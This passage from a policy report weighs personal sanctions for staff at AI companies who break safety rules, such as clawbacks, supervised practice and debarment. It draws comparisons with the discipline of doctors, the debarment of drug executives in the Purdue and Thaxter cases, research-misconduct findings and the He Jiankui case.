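At the end of year two, the company can cancel $70 million by forfeiture and would need a clawback only for the remaining $30 million. By the end of year six, it can cancel only $10 million. If it had instead held the whole 40% until the end of year seven, it could still cancel $40 million.

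The difference matters for deterrence. If the violation brings a release forward and lifts the share price by 1%, the executive gains $1 million. With a 10% chance that the board discovers and proves the violation, forfeiture in year two has an expected cost of $7 million, which is enough to deter. In year six, the expected cost is $1 million, the same as the gain. The longer holding period would raise the year-six cost to $4 million.

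A clawback of the shares already handed over could add as much as $90 million in year six, but collecting it would be difficult. The executive may have sold the shares and spent the proceeds, moved the shares into a trust, or given them away. Anthropic's founders have promised to donate 80% of their shares to charity, and recovering a donation from a charity would be harder, and less appealing, than cancelling shares the company still holds.

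Tax makes repayment harder. If the executive paid 50% tax on the $90 million, they have only $45 million of it left and would need another $45 million from their other wealth to repay the full amount. American tax law can give relief to someone who repays income from an earlier year, but this can be uncertain if the person knew they had no right to the money. A clause could recover only the after-tax amount, but that would weaken the penalty. Holding shares back avoids most of the problem if income tax is due only when the company hands them over.

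Proving a violation may be the hardest part of a safety clawback. An accounting restatement is public and dated, but colleagues may disagree for months about whether someone broke a safety rule. The clawback clause could name events that are easier to check, such as an altered test result, a missed deadline for reporting an incident or an auditor's finding that the company had not followed its safety framework. The company could freeze the held-back shares while it investigated. It might have to sue to recover shares it had already handed over, and California restricts employers from taking back wages they have paid.

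A clause that required no fault would be simpler, but it would punish honest errors. As a compromise, the company could recover a bonus for launching on time whenever the launch depended on skipping a required test, because nobody had earned that bonus. It could cancel the executive's other shares only for reckless or deliberate conduct.

Executives would probably demand higher pay in return. Someone who saw a 2% chance of wrongly losing $40 million in held-back shares would want about $800,000 more, plus some compensation for the wait. That is a small cost for a frontier developer, but a rival could recruit the executive by offering a contract without such a clause. New employers often replace the shares recruits give up by leaving, which could undo the sanction entirely. British rules address this by letting a banker's former employer ask for cuts to the replacement award if it later discovers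 misconduct. Lawmakers could apply the same rule to every frontier developer, so that a safety clause would follow executives between companies.

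## Medical discipline and supervised practice

Medical regulators use supervised practice to try to make doctors better at their jobs, whereas a clawback only takes money from a careless manager. Each American state has at least one board that licenses and disciplines doctors. Britain has a single regulator for doctors, the General Medical Council (GMC).

Medical regulators judge competence as well as honesty. *Medical Board Discipline of Physicians for Spreading Medical Misinformation* examined 3,128 disciplinary proceedings, involving 6,655 offences, in the five most populous states. Negligence was the largest category, at 29%, and poor record-keeping made up another 15%. FINRA, by contrast, imposes most of its bars for dishonesty or for refusing to answer questions.

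### A complaint in California

When someone complains to the Medical Board of California, for example that a surgeon ignored signs of infection, staff first decide whether the complaint is worth pursuing. Most complaints go no further. In the year to June 2025, the board received 9,707 complaints and referred 1,012 for further investigation, according to Hooper Lundy's *Highlights from the Medical Board of California 2024-2025 Annual Report*.

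If this complaint is among them, an investigator collects the records and interviews the surgeon, and an outside doctor in the same field gives an opinion on the care. The state's lawyers can then file a formal accusation. If the surgeon seems too dangerous to keep working in the meantime, a judge can suspend the licence at once. Otherwise the surgeon keeps working until the case ends.

The surgeon can contest the accusation before an administrative law judge, who proposes a decision to the board. Many doctors settle instead. At four meetings between July 2025 and April 2026, the Oregon Medical Board issued 24 actions, all with the doctors' agreement. Four of these were corrective action agreements, which the board describes as public but not disciplinary (Oregon Medical Board, 2025).

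The Medical Board of California can publicly reprimand a doctor, impose probation, suspend the licence for up to a year or revoke it, according to its *Accusation/Petition to Revoke Probation* (2018). Probation is the usual route to supervised practice. Under the board's *Manual of Model Disciplinary Orders and Disciplinary Guidelines* (2016), the board revokes the licence but puts the revocation on hold for a number of years while the doctor meets conditions. A doctor who breaks them could lose the licence after a further hearing, so probation carries a much more definite threat than a warning does.

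A decision by the Medical Board of California (2020) describes a doctor whose probation began in December 2016. He could not prescribe the most tightly controlled medicines, which include strong opioids, until he passed a prescribing course. He also had to keep a log of controlled drugs, take 40 hours of other courses and have a pain specialist report on his work every quarter. In 2018 the board opened a case to revoke his probation.

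A doctor whose licence the board has revoked must wait several years before applying to get it back, and must then show that they are safe to practise. A doctor on probation can ask for it to end early. The Medical Board of California (2025) put the average cost of a hearing at $19,043, plus staff time of $1,949 for a request to change or end probation and $3,738 for a request to regain a licence. *Medical Board of California Approves Regulation on Fees for Petitions* (McPherson, 2026) reports that the state approved a rule in December 2025 that charges doctors for these costs. Most surgeons can afford a bill of more than $20,000, but a doctor who has been out of work for years may struggle to pay it.

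### The same complaint in Britain

GMC staff would also sort the complaint first, and they close most cases without action at this stage or later. If the surgeon might be dangerous, a tribunal can impose interim conditions or an interim suspension for up to 18 months, with regular reviews. After the investigation, two case examiners, one a doctor and one not, can close the case, issue a warning, agree conditions (called undertakings) with the surgeon or send the case to a full tribunal.

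The Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service runs hearings on whether UK doctors are fit to practise. The General Medical Council funds it, but its tribunals make their own decisions. A tribunal first decides what happened, and then whether the doctor's fitness to practise is impaired at the time of the hearing. A doctor who made a serious error three years ago but has since retrained may face no restriction. If the doctor's fitness is still impaired, the tribunal can set conditions for up to three years, suspend the doctor for up to 12 months or strike them off the register. It can renew conditions and suspensions. A doctor who has been struck off must wait five years before applying to return.

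In *Doctors Playing Lawyers*, Allensworth and Gallagher (2024) compared disciplinary decisions in Britain with those in one American state. They found the British outcomes harsher and considered them more appropriate. They recommend that American boards move towards the British model, which relies more on legal expertise, written guidance and people from outside the profession. Doctors can judge whether another doctor's treatment was reasonable, but they may be too forgiving in setting the penalty.

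### What supervised practice involves

The California medical board's disciplinary manual contains 23 optional conditions, which the board chooses to fit the case, and 11 standard ones that appear in nearly every probation order. A doctor who needs a monitor must propose one for the board's approval. The monitor must be a licensed doctor in the same field with no business or personal ties to the supervised doctor. The monitor reads the accusation and the board's decision, inspects a sample of patient records and reports every quarter on whether the care meets the standard. If the doctor can't find an acceptable monitor in time, the board can order them to stop practising.

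The board can also bar the doctor from performing a specific procedure, such as a type of surgery, or require a chaperone when the doctor sees certain patients. It can forbid solo practice so that colleagues can notice problems. The doctor must tell every hospital where they work about the order and sign a declaration each quarter that they have complied.

Doctors pay for their own monitor and for the board's costs in supervising them. Instead of a monitor, California accepts the UC San Diego PACE Program's Physician Enhancement Program (PEP), which reviews records throughout the year and sends someone to the practice every six months to interview the doctor and watch patient visits. In Washington State, staff of the Washington Medical Commission visit practices themselves and carry out about 60 reviews a year.

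Probation ends when the doctor completes the term and meets every condition. Time away from medicine generally doesn't count toward the term. Under an earlier edition of the manual, a doctor had to practise for at least 40 hours a month in California, according to JD Supra (2017). The current edition also accepts work in another state if the doctor is also on probation there.

The manual also sets deadlines for emergencies. If a doctor who must abstain from drugs or alcohol fails a test, the board orders them to stop work immediately. The board then has 30 days to file a case and must hold a hearing within 30 days of the doctor's request. If it misses either deadline, the order lapses. The judge and the board normally have 15 days each to decide, so the doctor should have an answer in about three months. A temporary suspension for AI staff would need similar time limits, because an innocent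 researcher could lose their place on a project after a few months away.

### How well monitoring works

In the largest study here, *Five year outcomes in a cohort study of physicians*, McLellan, Skipper and colleagues (2008) followed 904 doctors with alcohol or drug problems who entered 16 state programmes between 1995 and 2001. Each doctor signed a contract to complete treatment and then accept monitoring, usually for five years. As long as they complied, their programme took no further action and didn't report them.

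Doctors in the monitoring programmes phoned every working day to find out whether they had to give a urine sample. They gave one about four times a month at first, and later once or twice a month. The laboratory typically tested for 20 substances. Programme staff also visited workplaces unannounced. After a first positive test, most programmes increased treatment or monitoring, and 42% reported the doctor to a licensing board or another body. Programmes almost always reported a second positive test.

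| Outcome | Number of doctors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Followed for five years | 802 | 100% |
| Completed the contract or had it extended | 647 | 81% |
| Failed to complete it | 155 | 19% |
| Licensed and working after five years | 631 | 79% |
| Licence revoked | 87 | 11% |

Of the 647 doctors who completed or extended their contracts, 126 tested positive at least once, and 33 of those tested positive again. The records included one case of harm to a patient, though less obvious harm would not appear in them. The average programme spent $521,000 a year on 65 to 75 doctors, or roughly $7,400 each, excluding treatment. A charge on every doctor's licence fee, about $23 in most states, covered most of this.

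These results are encouraging, but the study had no comparison group of similar, unmonitored doctors. The 16 programmes were the ones with good electronic records, so they may have been better run than most. Another 102 doctors moved out of their programme's area, 24 of them without notifying the programme. Counting those 24 as failures would raise the failure rate only from 19% to 22%. *A systematic review of the efficacy, effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of workplace-based interventions*, published later, cites 14 other studies of health professionals, in which 56% to 86% of the doctors stayed abstinent.

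Addiction is also unusually easy to monitor because a laboratory can detect a relapse within days, whereas no such test exists for carelessness. *Competence Assessment and Structured Educational Remediation* (2022) is more relevant to carelessness. It covered 34 doctors, nearly all referred by licensing boards, mainly over substandard care. Thirteen had completed a tailored retraining programme before monitoring began, while the other 21 went straight into monitoring. Reviewers in each doctor's speciality then rated a total of 2,073 patient records without knowing who had retrained.

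The reviewers found substandard care in 14% of the records from doctors who had only been monitored, compared with 3% from those who had retrained. The notes were too poor for them to judge the care in another 20% of the first group's records and 6% of the second's. So monitoring seems to find bad work without necessarily correcting it. However, the retrained group included only doctors who had successfully finished the programme, and they may have been more capable or motivated. The organisation that ran the study also sells the training.

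Canadian results are mixed. The same article describes an Ontario study in which all 81 doctors who had received help were practising as well as their peers about six years later. In Quebec, only 30% to 40% of poorly performing doctors improved after retraining.

### Repeat discipline and early warnings

Grant and Alfred's 2007 study of American medical boards found many repeat offenders and wide differences in the penalties boards gave for similar violations. According to the summary in California Healthline's *Doctors and Nurses*, the study recommended rehabilitation for doctors who could improve and licence revocation for those who kept offending.

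Washington State disciplined 975 doctors and physician assistants between 2008 and 2020. *An Evaluation of Clinicians with Subsequent Disciplinary Actions* (2022) found that the state disciplined 6.8% of them again. Almost half of the later penalties were for breaking an earlier order, which might mean ignoring a ban on a dangerous procedure or only failing to send in a report. Since 2017 the state has given each doctor under an order a compliance officer, who explains the conditions and checks in regularly.

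About 53% of the repeat offenders worked alone, compared with 7% of all practitioners in the state. Isolation may have let their habits worsen, or they may have worked alone because nobody wanted to employ them. In either case, the difference supports the condition that bans solo practice.

*Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues, 2005) looked for early signs of trouble by comparing the student files of 235 disciplined doctors with those of 469 others from the same three medical schools. Reports of unprofessional behaviour appeared in 39% of the disciplined doctors' files and 19% of the others'. After adjustment for grades and other factors, the odds of later discipline were three times as high for students with such reports, and more than eight times as high for the most irresponsible students, who had, for example,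 repeatedly missed clinics or failed to follow up on patients.

A bad report in medical school would still be a poor reason to exclude anyone. If boards eventually discipline 5% of doctors, then among 1,000 students, about 20 who are later disciplined would have a bad report, but so would about 180 who are not. A school that expelled everyone with a bad report would be wrong about nine times out of ten. Similar warnings about an AI engineer, such as ignored review comments or skipped checks, might justify closer supervision but not a ban.

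The chance of discipline also depends on where a doctor works. In 2007, Alaska took 8.33 disciplinary actions per 1,000 doctors and South Carolina took 1.18, according to KFF Health News' *Disciplinary Action Against Physicians Dropped 6% From 2006 to 2007, Report Finds*. A sevenfold gap is hard to explain by chance alone, though Alaska has so few doctors that a handful of cases can change its rate. Public Citizen's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023* argues that such gaps reflect how boards perform, because there is no reason to think doctors in one state are worse than those in another. If several states enforced AI safety laws separately, two engineers could face very different penalties for the same act.

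### Doctors who move between states

American doctors need a licence in each state where they practise, and it used to be fairly easy for a doctor who lost a licence in one state to start again in another. In 1985 an Illinois court convicted Michael Swango, a doctor, of poisoning his co-workers. In the early 1990s he lied about his past to get hospital training posts in South Dakota and then New York, and he later admitted murdering patients.

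In 1986 Congress passed a law to make it harder for incompetent doctors to move between states without their records being discovered. The federal database it created, the National Practitioner Data Bank, opened in 1990. Licensing boards report disciplinary actions to it, and insurers report malpractice payments. Hospitals must report when they restrict a doctor's right to treat patients there over competence or conduct, if the restriction lasts more than 30 days. They must also report a doctor who resigns to avoid an investigation. Hospitals must search the database before letting a doctor practise there and every two years afterwards. The public can't look up a doctor by name, as they can a broker in BrokerCheck.

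A hospital that wants to avoid a dispute can avoid reporting a doctor to the database by keeping a restriction to 30 days or letting the doctor leave before any investigation starts, and the next employer may then learn nothing. Medical boards don't always act on the reports that hospitals do make. Wolfe's *State Medical Boards Fail to Discipline Doctors With Hospital Actions Against Them* identified 5,887 doctors whom a hospital had reported but no board had disciplined. Some of these cases may not have justified losing a licence, but hospital colleagues had seen the doctors' work first-hand.

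When one state disciplines a doctor, others often follow. This closes some of the gaps between states, but it also makes repeat offending look more common than it is, because two penalties may be for the same conduct. A similar system would be useful in the AI industry, where companies may prefer to let a careless employee resign quietly. To work, it would have to require a report whenever someone left during a safety investigation.

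### Distress and defensive practice

Being investigated can itself be a severe penalty. *The impact of complaints procedures on the welfare, health and clinical practise* (Bourne, Wynants and colleagues, 2015) reports on a survey, completed by 7,926 British doctors, about complaints ranging from informal ones to GMC referrals.

| Most serious recent complaint | Moderate or severe depression | Thoughts of self-harm |
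|---|---|---|
| None, and no past complaints | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| Informal complaint | 12.0% | 6.4% |
| Formal complaint | 15.6% | 9.0% |
| Referral to the GMC | 26.3% | 15.3% |

Many doctors also said they had started to practise defensively, either by hedging, such as ordering unnecessary tests, or by avoiding difficult patients or procedures. Among doctors with a recent complaint, 89% reported hedging and 50% reported avoidance. Doctors who had never had a complaint reported almost as much of both after seeing what happened to colleagues (82% and 46%). Fear of discipline may therefore change the behaviour of many more people than a regulator investigates.

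The survey probably overstates the problem. Only 11.4% of the doctors invited responded, and those with bad experiences may have been keener to respond. The hedging figure includes anyone who reported even one of nine overcautious habits, however rarely. A survey at a single point in time also can't prove that complaints caused the distress, since a depressed doctor may make more mistakes and so draw more complaints. On the other hand, the survey missed doctors the GMC had already struck off.

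An AI evaluator could hedge by marking every model as dangerous, or avoid risk by refusing to test for biological weapons. Hedging may be worth the delay from extra testing if a mistake could cause a catastrophe. Avoidance is much more harmful because it leaves the hardest tests to less careful people or to nobody. Bourne and colleagues also found that both habits became slightly more common among doctors the longer an investigation had lasted, which is a good reason to decide cases quickly.

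### The Bawa-Garba case

Jack Adcock, aged six, died of sepsis at Leicester Royal Infirmary in February 2011. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee children's doctor who had recently returned from maternity leave, was in charge of his care that day. She failed to recognise how ill he was and didn't ask her senior consultant to examine him. But the consultant was away from the hospital until the afternoon, colleagues were absent, and a computer failure delayed the blood test results by hours.

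In 2015 a jury convicted Bawa-Garba of manslaughter by gross negligence, and the judge gave her a two-year suspended prison sentence. In June 2017 a medical tribunal suspended her for 12 months, taking into account the hospital's failings and the good work she had done since. The GMC thought this too lenient and appealed. In January 2018 the High Court struck her off, holding that the tribunal had given too little weight to the jury's verdict.

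The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in August 2018 and restored the suspension. It reasoned that the jury had decided whether she had committed a crime, while the tribunal had to decide what would protect patients and public confidence in the profession. The tribunal could therefore consider the conditions she had worked under, and a manslaughter conviction did not require it to end her career. In 2019 another tribunal let her return to work under supervision.

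Many doctors were alarmed because they could imagine making the same mistakes on an understaffed ward. Some became afraid to write honestly about their errors. A government-ordered review in 2018 recommended that the GMC lose its right to appeal against tribunal decisions.

The case raised a practical problem as well as a question of fairness. Striking off one trainee would not have repaired the computers or filled the rota, and her replacement would have worked on the same ward. Before deciding on a ban after an AI accident, a regulator should likewise ask how much time the evaluator had, who was available to help and whether managers had ignored warnings. Managers who ignored warnings may deserve a heavier sanction than the evaluator who signed the report.

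### Supervised practice at an AI company

Several medical conditions have fairly close equivalents at an AI company.

| Condition on a doctor | Possible condition on AI staff |
|---|---|
| A monitor reviews patient records | An outside evaluator repeats a sample of the person's safety tests |
| No solo practice | No sole access to model weights, the files that make up a trained model |
| A ban on certain procedures | No power to approve a release without a second signature |
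| A log of controlled drugs | A log of every disabled safeguard, which the person cannot edit |
| A copy of the order goes to every hospital | A copy of the order goes to every AI employer |

Companies could apply some of these to everyone. Requiring two people to unlock a model's weights is sensible security even if both have perfect records. For someone under sanction, the regulator would choose the second person and make sure that person didn't report to the same manager or earn a bonus for launching on time. Otherwise the second person's approval could become a formality.

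The monitor's job would be harder than in medicine. An experienced surgeon can usually say whether a competent colleague would have noticed an infection, but AI evaluators still disagree about which tests a new model needs. A regulator could start with the simpler question of whether the person ran the tests that the company's own safety framework required. This would catch skipped and falsified tests, but not a careful test based on a bad method.

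Finding an independent monitor would also be difficult. California has many thousands of doctors, so a surgeon can usually find a qualified stranger to review their work. Most people who understand frontier models well enough work for the sanctioned person's company or a competitor, and a company wouldn't want a competitor's employee to inspect its unreleased model. Government evaluators of the kind proposed in the SAFE AI Act, or academics who had signed confidentiality agreements, might be able to serve as monitors.

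Doctors make many similar decisions, which gives a monitor plenty to check. In the retraining study, reviewers read about 41 records for each doctor who was only monitored. If 14% of a doctor's cases are substandard and each case is independent, the chance of finding no fault in 41 records is about 0.2%. An executive who approves two model releases a year makes only ten decisions in five years. At the same error rate, the chance that all ten would be sound is 22%, and a single bad one could be catastrophic. Supervised practice is therefore better suited to engineers and evaluators, who run tests or change code every week. For an executive with a record of reckless approvals, taking away the power to approve releases would be safer.

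## Debarment of drug executives and scientists

Even without a licensing system, a government can keep someone out of an industry by refusing to pay or approve companies that give them work. American agencies do this mainly through three lists of excluded people. One covers federal contracts and grants, another covers public health programmes such as Medicare, and a third, kept by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covers the drug industry.

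### How the lists work

| | Contracts and grants | Public health programmes | Drug industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The agency concerned, usually for the whole government | The health department's inspector general | The FDA |
| Common triggers | Fraud conviction, serious breach of contract, other proof of dishonesty | Conviction for a health-care crime, loss of a professional licence | Conviction for a crime connected with drug regulation |
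| Proof | More likely than not | Usually an existing conviction or licensing decision | Usually an existing conviction |
| Length | Usually up to three years | At least five years for more serious crimes, three as the starting point for many misdemeanours | Permanent for felonies, up to five years per offence for misdemeanours |
| Who checks the list | Officials awarding contracts, and organisations passing on federal money | Hospitals and other employers that bill the programmes | Drug companies, which must certify that they used no debarred person |

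Debarment under the contract and grant rules depends on "present responsibility", meaning whether the government can trust the person now. Officials may not use debarment as a punishment, so they have to consider whether the person has admitted the misconduct, repaid the money or changed how they work. In an urgent case the agency can suspend someone on weaker evidence than debarment requires, usually for no more than a year unless court proceedings begin. The grant rules also cover people in technical posts who can substantially influence the funded work, so they could apply to an AI evaluator who manages nobody.

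Federal inspectors general recorded 3,804 suspensions or debarments in the 2025 fiscal year, according to CIGIE's *Annual Report to the President and Congress*. In *Suspension And Debarment*, Robbins (2025) counted 258 exclusions at a group of major agencies that year, down from 415 the year before and the fewest in ten years of counting. The two totals cover different agencies, but the drop in the second suggests that some large agencies are using suspension and debarment less.

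The health programmes won't pay for anything an excluded person provides, orders or prescribes. They pay for so much American health care that few employers in the field can hire someone who is excluded. The exclusion list contains tens of thousands of names, and some terms are very long. The inspector general excluded one man for at least 62 years, according to the HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Jose Manuel Goyos* (2026).

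Congress gave the FDA the power of debarment in 1992, after some generic drug makers bribed FDA staff and submitted false data. Under the U.S. Code (2014), a debarred person may not provide services "in any capacity" to a company with an approved or pending drug application, so the ban covers jobs such as accounting as well as scientific work. In February 2026 the FDA's debarment list had 150 people and no companies, and 142 of the debarments were permanent. The FDA added 11 people in 2024, two in 2025 and one in the first months of 2026.

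One of the 150, Paul Kornak, coordinated drug trials at a veterans' hospital in Albany. He altered medical records to enrol patients who did not qualify, and one of them died. His conduct was very similar to falsifying an AI safety test. He pleaded guilty in 2005, but the FDA did not debar him until 2009.

### The Purdue executives

In 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, admitted that employees had fraudulently marketed the painkiller OxyContin as less addictive than its rivals. The company pleaded guilty to a felony and paid about $600 million. Michael Friedman, who had been chief operating officer and then chief executive, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, as did the chief scientist, Paul Goldenheim, and the general counsel, Howard Udell. All three admitted that they had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the fraud and had done neither. Prosecutors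 did not have to prove that the executives knew about it.

According to the D.C. Circuit's *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012), the judge fined each man $5,000, put him on probation for three years and ordered 400 hours of community service. Together they also had to give up about $34.5 million in pay. The health department then excluded them for 20 years, but cut this to 15 because they had helped law enforcement fight abuse of the drug. Its appeals board cut the term to 12 years because the record held no substantial evidence that the false marketing had harmed patients.

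The executives argued that they could not be excluded at all, because the law allowed exclusion for a misdemeanour "relating to fraud", and fraud requires intent, which nobody had proved. The appeals court rejected this argument, holding that "relating" referred to the facts of the case, and their crime was failing to stop a fraud. It also rejected their claim that ending a career without proof of fault denied them due process. It reasoned that exclusion was not a criminal penalty and that the government could refuse to deal with senior officers who had failed to prevent a fraud against it.

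The court sent the case back over the length of exclusion, however, because the department had not explained why 12 years departed from its own practice. It did not rule that 12 years was too long. The statute's starting point for such misdemeanours was three years, and the longest exclusion the board had previously approved under the same provision seems to have been four. The board had defended 12 years by citing other long exclusions, but all of those started from a five-year minimum and involved felonies or people sentenced to custody.

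One of the three judges, David Sentelle, would have upheld the 12 years. Stephen Williams objected to the length, and also thought the department had never said how close to fraud a misdemeanour had to be. He thought this omission mattered especially because the men had spent their lives acquiring skills specific to the drug industry. An AI regulator could avoid a dispute over length by publishing ranges like FINRA's.

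The executives may have known about the misconduct, even though this was not proved. In 2018 The New York Times reported that prosecutors had recommended felony charges against all three in 2006, but that senior Justice Department officials had not supported them. No court tested the prosecutors' evidence. The misdemeanour charge let the government obtain convictions without a trial over what each man knew, which left that question open.

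### Responsibility without knowledge

These pleas are based on the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which lets a court convict a manager of certain crimes by the company if the manager had the power to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. The Supreme Court accepted this doctrine in United States v. Dotterweich (1943), a case against the head of a company that had shipped mislabelled and substandard drugs. The Court said Congress had put the burden on people who make and distribute drugs because consumers cannot protect themselves.

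In United States v. Park (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a national supermarket chain's president over rats in the company's warehouses, even though he had delegated the cleaning to others. He was fined $250. The Court held that the law requires "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance" from people in such positions. Managers can still avoid conviction by showing that they were powerless to prevent the violation, so their title alone is not enough to convict them.

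There is a good case for this rule in an AI company. If liability required knowledge, a chief executive would be legally safer not asking whether the safety tests were finished. Knowledge is also scattered in a large organisation. An engineer may know that a safeguard failed, while the person who approves the release knows only that a report arrived. The executive is often the only person who can make sure that the approver learns what the engineer knows.

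But the rule can punish people for the size of their organisation. Suppose an AI executive oversees 200 engineers, each with an independent 0.1% chance a year of committing a serious violation. The chance of at least one violation in a year is about 18%. Even if excellent supervision halves each engineer's risk, the executive still has a nearly 10% chance each year, and a 39% chance over five years, of being held responsible for someone else's violation.

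In the same example, a fault requirement would roughly double the incentive that a ban gives executives to supervise well, which is consistent with Polinsky and Shavell's argument for a negligence standard. The five-year ban worked out at the start of this report cost the person about $4.3 million. If regulators detected every violation and banned the executive regardless of fault, good supervision would reduce the expected cost of a ban from about $780,000 a year to $410,000, a saving of $370,000. If they banned only executives who had supervised badly, good supervision would save the whole $780,000. The larger incentive depends on the regulator being able to recognise good supervision, which is difficult while AI companies still disagree about what it involves.

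The other objection is that exclusion is too severe. The Purdue executives pointed out that the Supreme Court had once defended crimes that require no proof of intent partly because the penalties were usually small and did little damage to a person's reputation. Park's $250 fine fits that description much better than a 12-year exclusion does.

Shaun Thaxter raised similar objections when the FDA debarred him. He had run the company that sold Suboxone Film, a treatment for opioid addiction. In 2012 an employee sent the Massachusetts Medicaid programme misleading figures on how often children were accidentally exposed to the drug. Thaxter pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in 2020 and was sentenced to six months in prison. FDA's *Shaun Thaxter; Denial of Hearing; Final Debarment Order* (2023) records his defence that the employee did not report to him directly, that he had not known of the false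 figures at the time, and that he ordered a correction when he learned of them in 2015.

The FDA debarred him for five years without a hearing. It replied that his plea rested on more than his position, because he had admitted failing to prevent the false statements and to correct them promptly. He had ordered the correction only after an investigation had begun. The FDA counted his clean record in his favour, but not enough to shorten the term.

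An AI law could adopt a middle standard from the federal contract rules, which let an agency attribute a company's misconduct to an officer who took part in it, knew of it or had reason to know. This standard would cover an executive who received repeated warnings about a safeguard and did not read them. It would usually not cover one whose evaluator carefully concealed a false result, but an executive who had dismantled the checks that would have exposed that result should also be considered at fault.

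### Scientists who falsify results

Scientists face a narrower rule. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), part of the US health department, oversees misconduct cases in research that the Public Health Service funds. Misconduct means fabricating or falsifying results, or plagiarizing. The evidence must show that the scientist more likely than not acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, so honest errors and ordinary carelessness don't count.

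Many cases end in a settlement. ORI may seek debarment from federal funding for several years, or the scientist may keep working under supervision. Typically, two or three senior colleagues who don't collaborate with the scientist inspect the raw data every quarter. They also check grant applications before submission and report to ORI every six months. The same check would suit an AI evaluator, because it compares claimed results with the original records.

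Several studies have tracked the careers of people ORI has sanctioned. *Scientific Misconduct* (Redman and Merz, 2008) found that many scientists with misconduct findings from 1994 to 2001 continued to publish, though less than before, and that some described severe personal and financial hardship. *Financial costs and personal consequences of research misconduct resulting in retracted publications* (Stern et al., 2014) found a much larger effect, with the median scientist's output falling by about 92%. *Life After Research Misconduct* (Galbraith, 2017) found that a substantial share still did research and a small minority later won new federal grants.

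A finding of misconduct therefore seriously harms most scientists' careers but does not reliably end them. It is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from debarment, because dismissal, retractions and bad publicity usually come at about the same time. Publication counts can also mislead, because a biologist who moves to a private company may stop publishing but keep doing the same experiments. An AI researcher could disappear from the publication record even more easily, because frontier developers keep much of their work secret.

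### The 2025 order on dangerous biology

Scientists can now also lose federal funding for dangerous experiments, even if they report the results honestly. In a May 2025 executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, President Trump told agencies to add new penalties to every life-science grant and contract. Anyone who breaks the rules may immediately lose current funding and be barred from new life-science grants for up to five years. The order mainly targets dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment.

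The order also lets agencies treat a scientist's violation as the university's own. This gives the university a strong reason to supervise its staff, since a violation in one laboratory could endanger the funding of hundreds of others. It may also give the university a reason not to report a violation it discovers before the agencies do.

Detailed rules were due within 120 days but took more than a year. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) requires lead scientists to state in writing whether a proposed project could involve dangerous gain-of-function research. A federal review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists answer no. If a funded experiment may unexpectedly have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

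The five-year penalty covers both failing to "recognize and report" such a result and making deliberately false statements. It could therefore punish an honest error, particularly because the definition depends on what could have "significant negative societal consequences". Even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will make it harder to know what the government will fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

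So far agencies have mostly used the order to stop projects rather than to punish people. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, issued a notice in June 2025 on terminating or suspending dangerous work. Potentially dangerous projects remain paused until NIH has its own rules, according to its *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Agencies have until January 2027 to write the penalties into their grants. None appears to have announced a five-year ban on a scientist under the order, so its deterrent effect is unknown.

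The policy also has two large gaps. A company that takes no federal money can still run the same experiments, and according to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would require a new statute. Purely computational work is also mostly exempt. If a scientist uses an AI model to design a more dangerous virus, the restrictions apply only if the proposal includes plans to make it or the work involves a foreign country or organisation on the government's list of concern.

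### He Jiankui

China has imposed much harsher sanctions on one scientist, but he returned to research within a year of leaving prison. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos whose genes he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, although safer ways of preventing infection existed. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. China did not make implanting edited embryos a specific crime until 2021.

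The authorities also banned him for life from working in assisted reproduction and from applying for public research money. After his release in April 2022, he set up a laboratory in Beijing to work on gene therapy for muscular dystrophy and sought private donations. In 2023 he proposed editing embryos again, this time to protect against Alzheimer's disease, starting with mice and then using human embryos that could not develop into a baby.

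These bans may have kept him from repeating his worst offence, as he has announced no further births from edited embryos since his release. But they left him free to do related work with private money, and notoriety probably helped him find supporters. Someone barred from working at a frontier AI developer for stealing a model or ignoring its dangers could likewise start a company with investors who admired the defiance, and a ban that covered only public funding would not prevent this.

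### Whether debarment could reach AI staff

Debarment works on drug executives because their employers cannot sell a drug without approval and depend heavily on public health programmes to pay for it. Frontier developers depend less on government money. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded several of them contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even if paid in a single year, $200 million would be only 4% of revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue, the level at which the strictest duties in the FRONTIER Act begin.

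A company could avoid the embarrassment of losing a government contract by moving a debarred engineer from government projects to its commercial models. The government might later buy access to those same models. To prevent this, the rule would have to follow the FDA's wording and bar the engineer from working for the company in any capacity.

Requiring approval for new models, as the MONITOR Act proposes, would give the government much more leverage. If a model would earn $10 million a day, a 30-day delay over a debarred employee would cost the company $300 million. Few employees are worth that much, so the company would check the debarment list carefully. Debarment would still not affect developers that released models abroad without seeking American approval.

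An AI list would also need a trigger other than conviction. The health department and the FDA mostly wait for a conviction, but American AI law creates so few crimes that an individual could commit that such a list would be almost empty. Waiting can also take too long. More than ten years passed between the false figures sent to Massachusetts and Thaxter's debarment, and an AI researcher could work on many generations of models in that time. The contract rules are a better template because they let an agency act on its own finding and suspend someone in the meantime.

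At present, debarment would affect outside evaluators and academics more than the people who run frontier developers. A university laboratory that tests models may depend on federal grants, and the FRONTIER Act's verification organisations would need a government licence. The government could refuse to fund or license any that employed someone who had falsified a safety test. That would protect an important check on developers, but an executive who had pressed for the false result could keep working.

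## Individual sanctions and error reporting in nuclear power and aviation

Engineers and pilots who make a dangerous mistake are often the first to know about it. Safety regulators want them to report it, but also want to remove people who break the rules on purpose. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bans individuals for deliberate misconduct, while the Federal Aviation Administration waives some penalties for pilots who promptly report honest mistakes.

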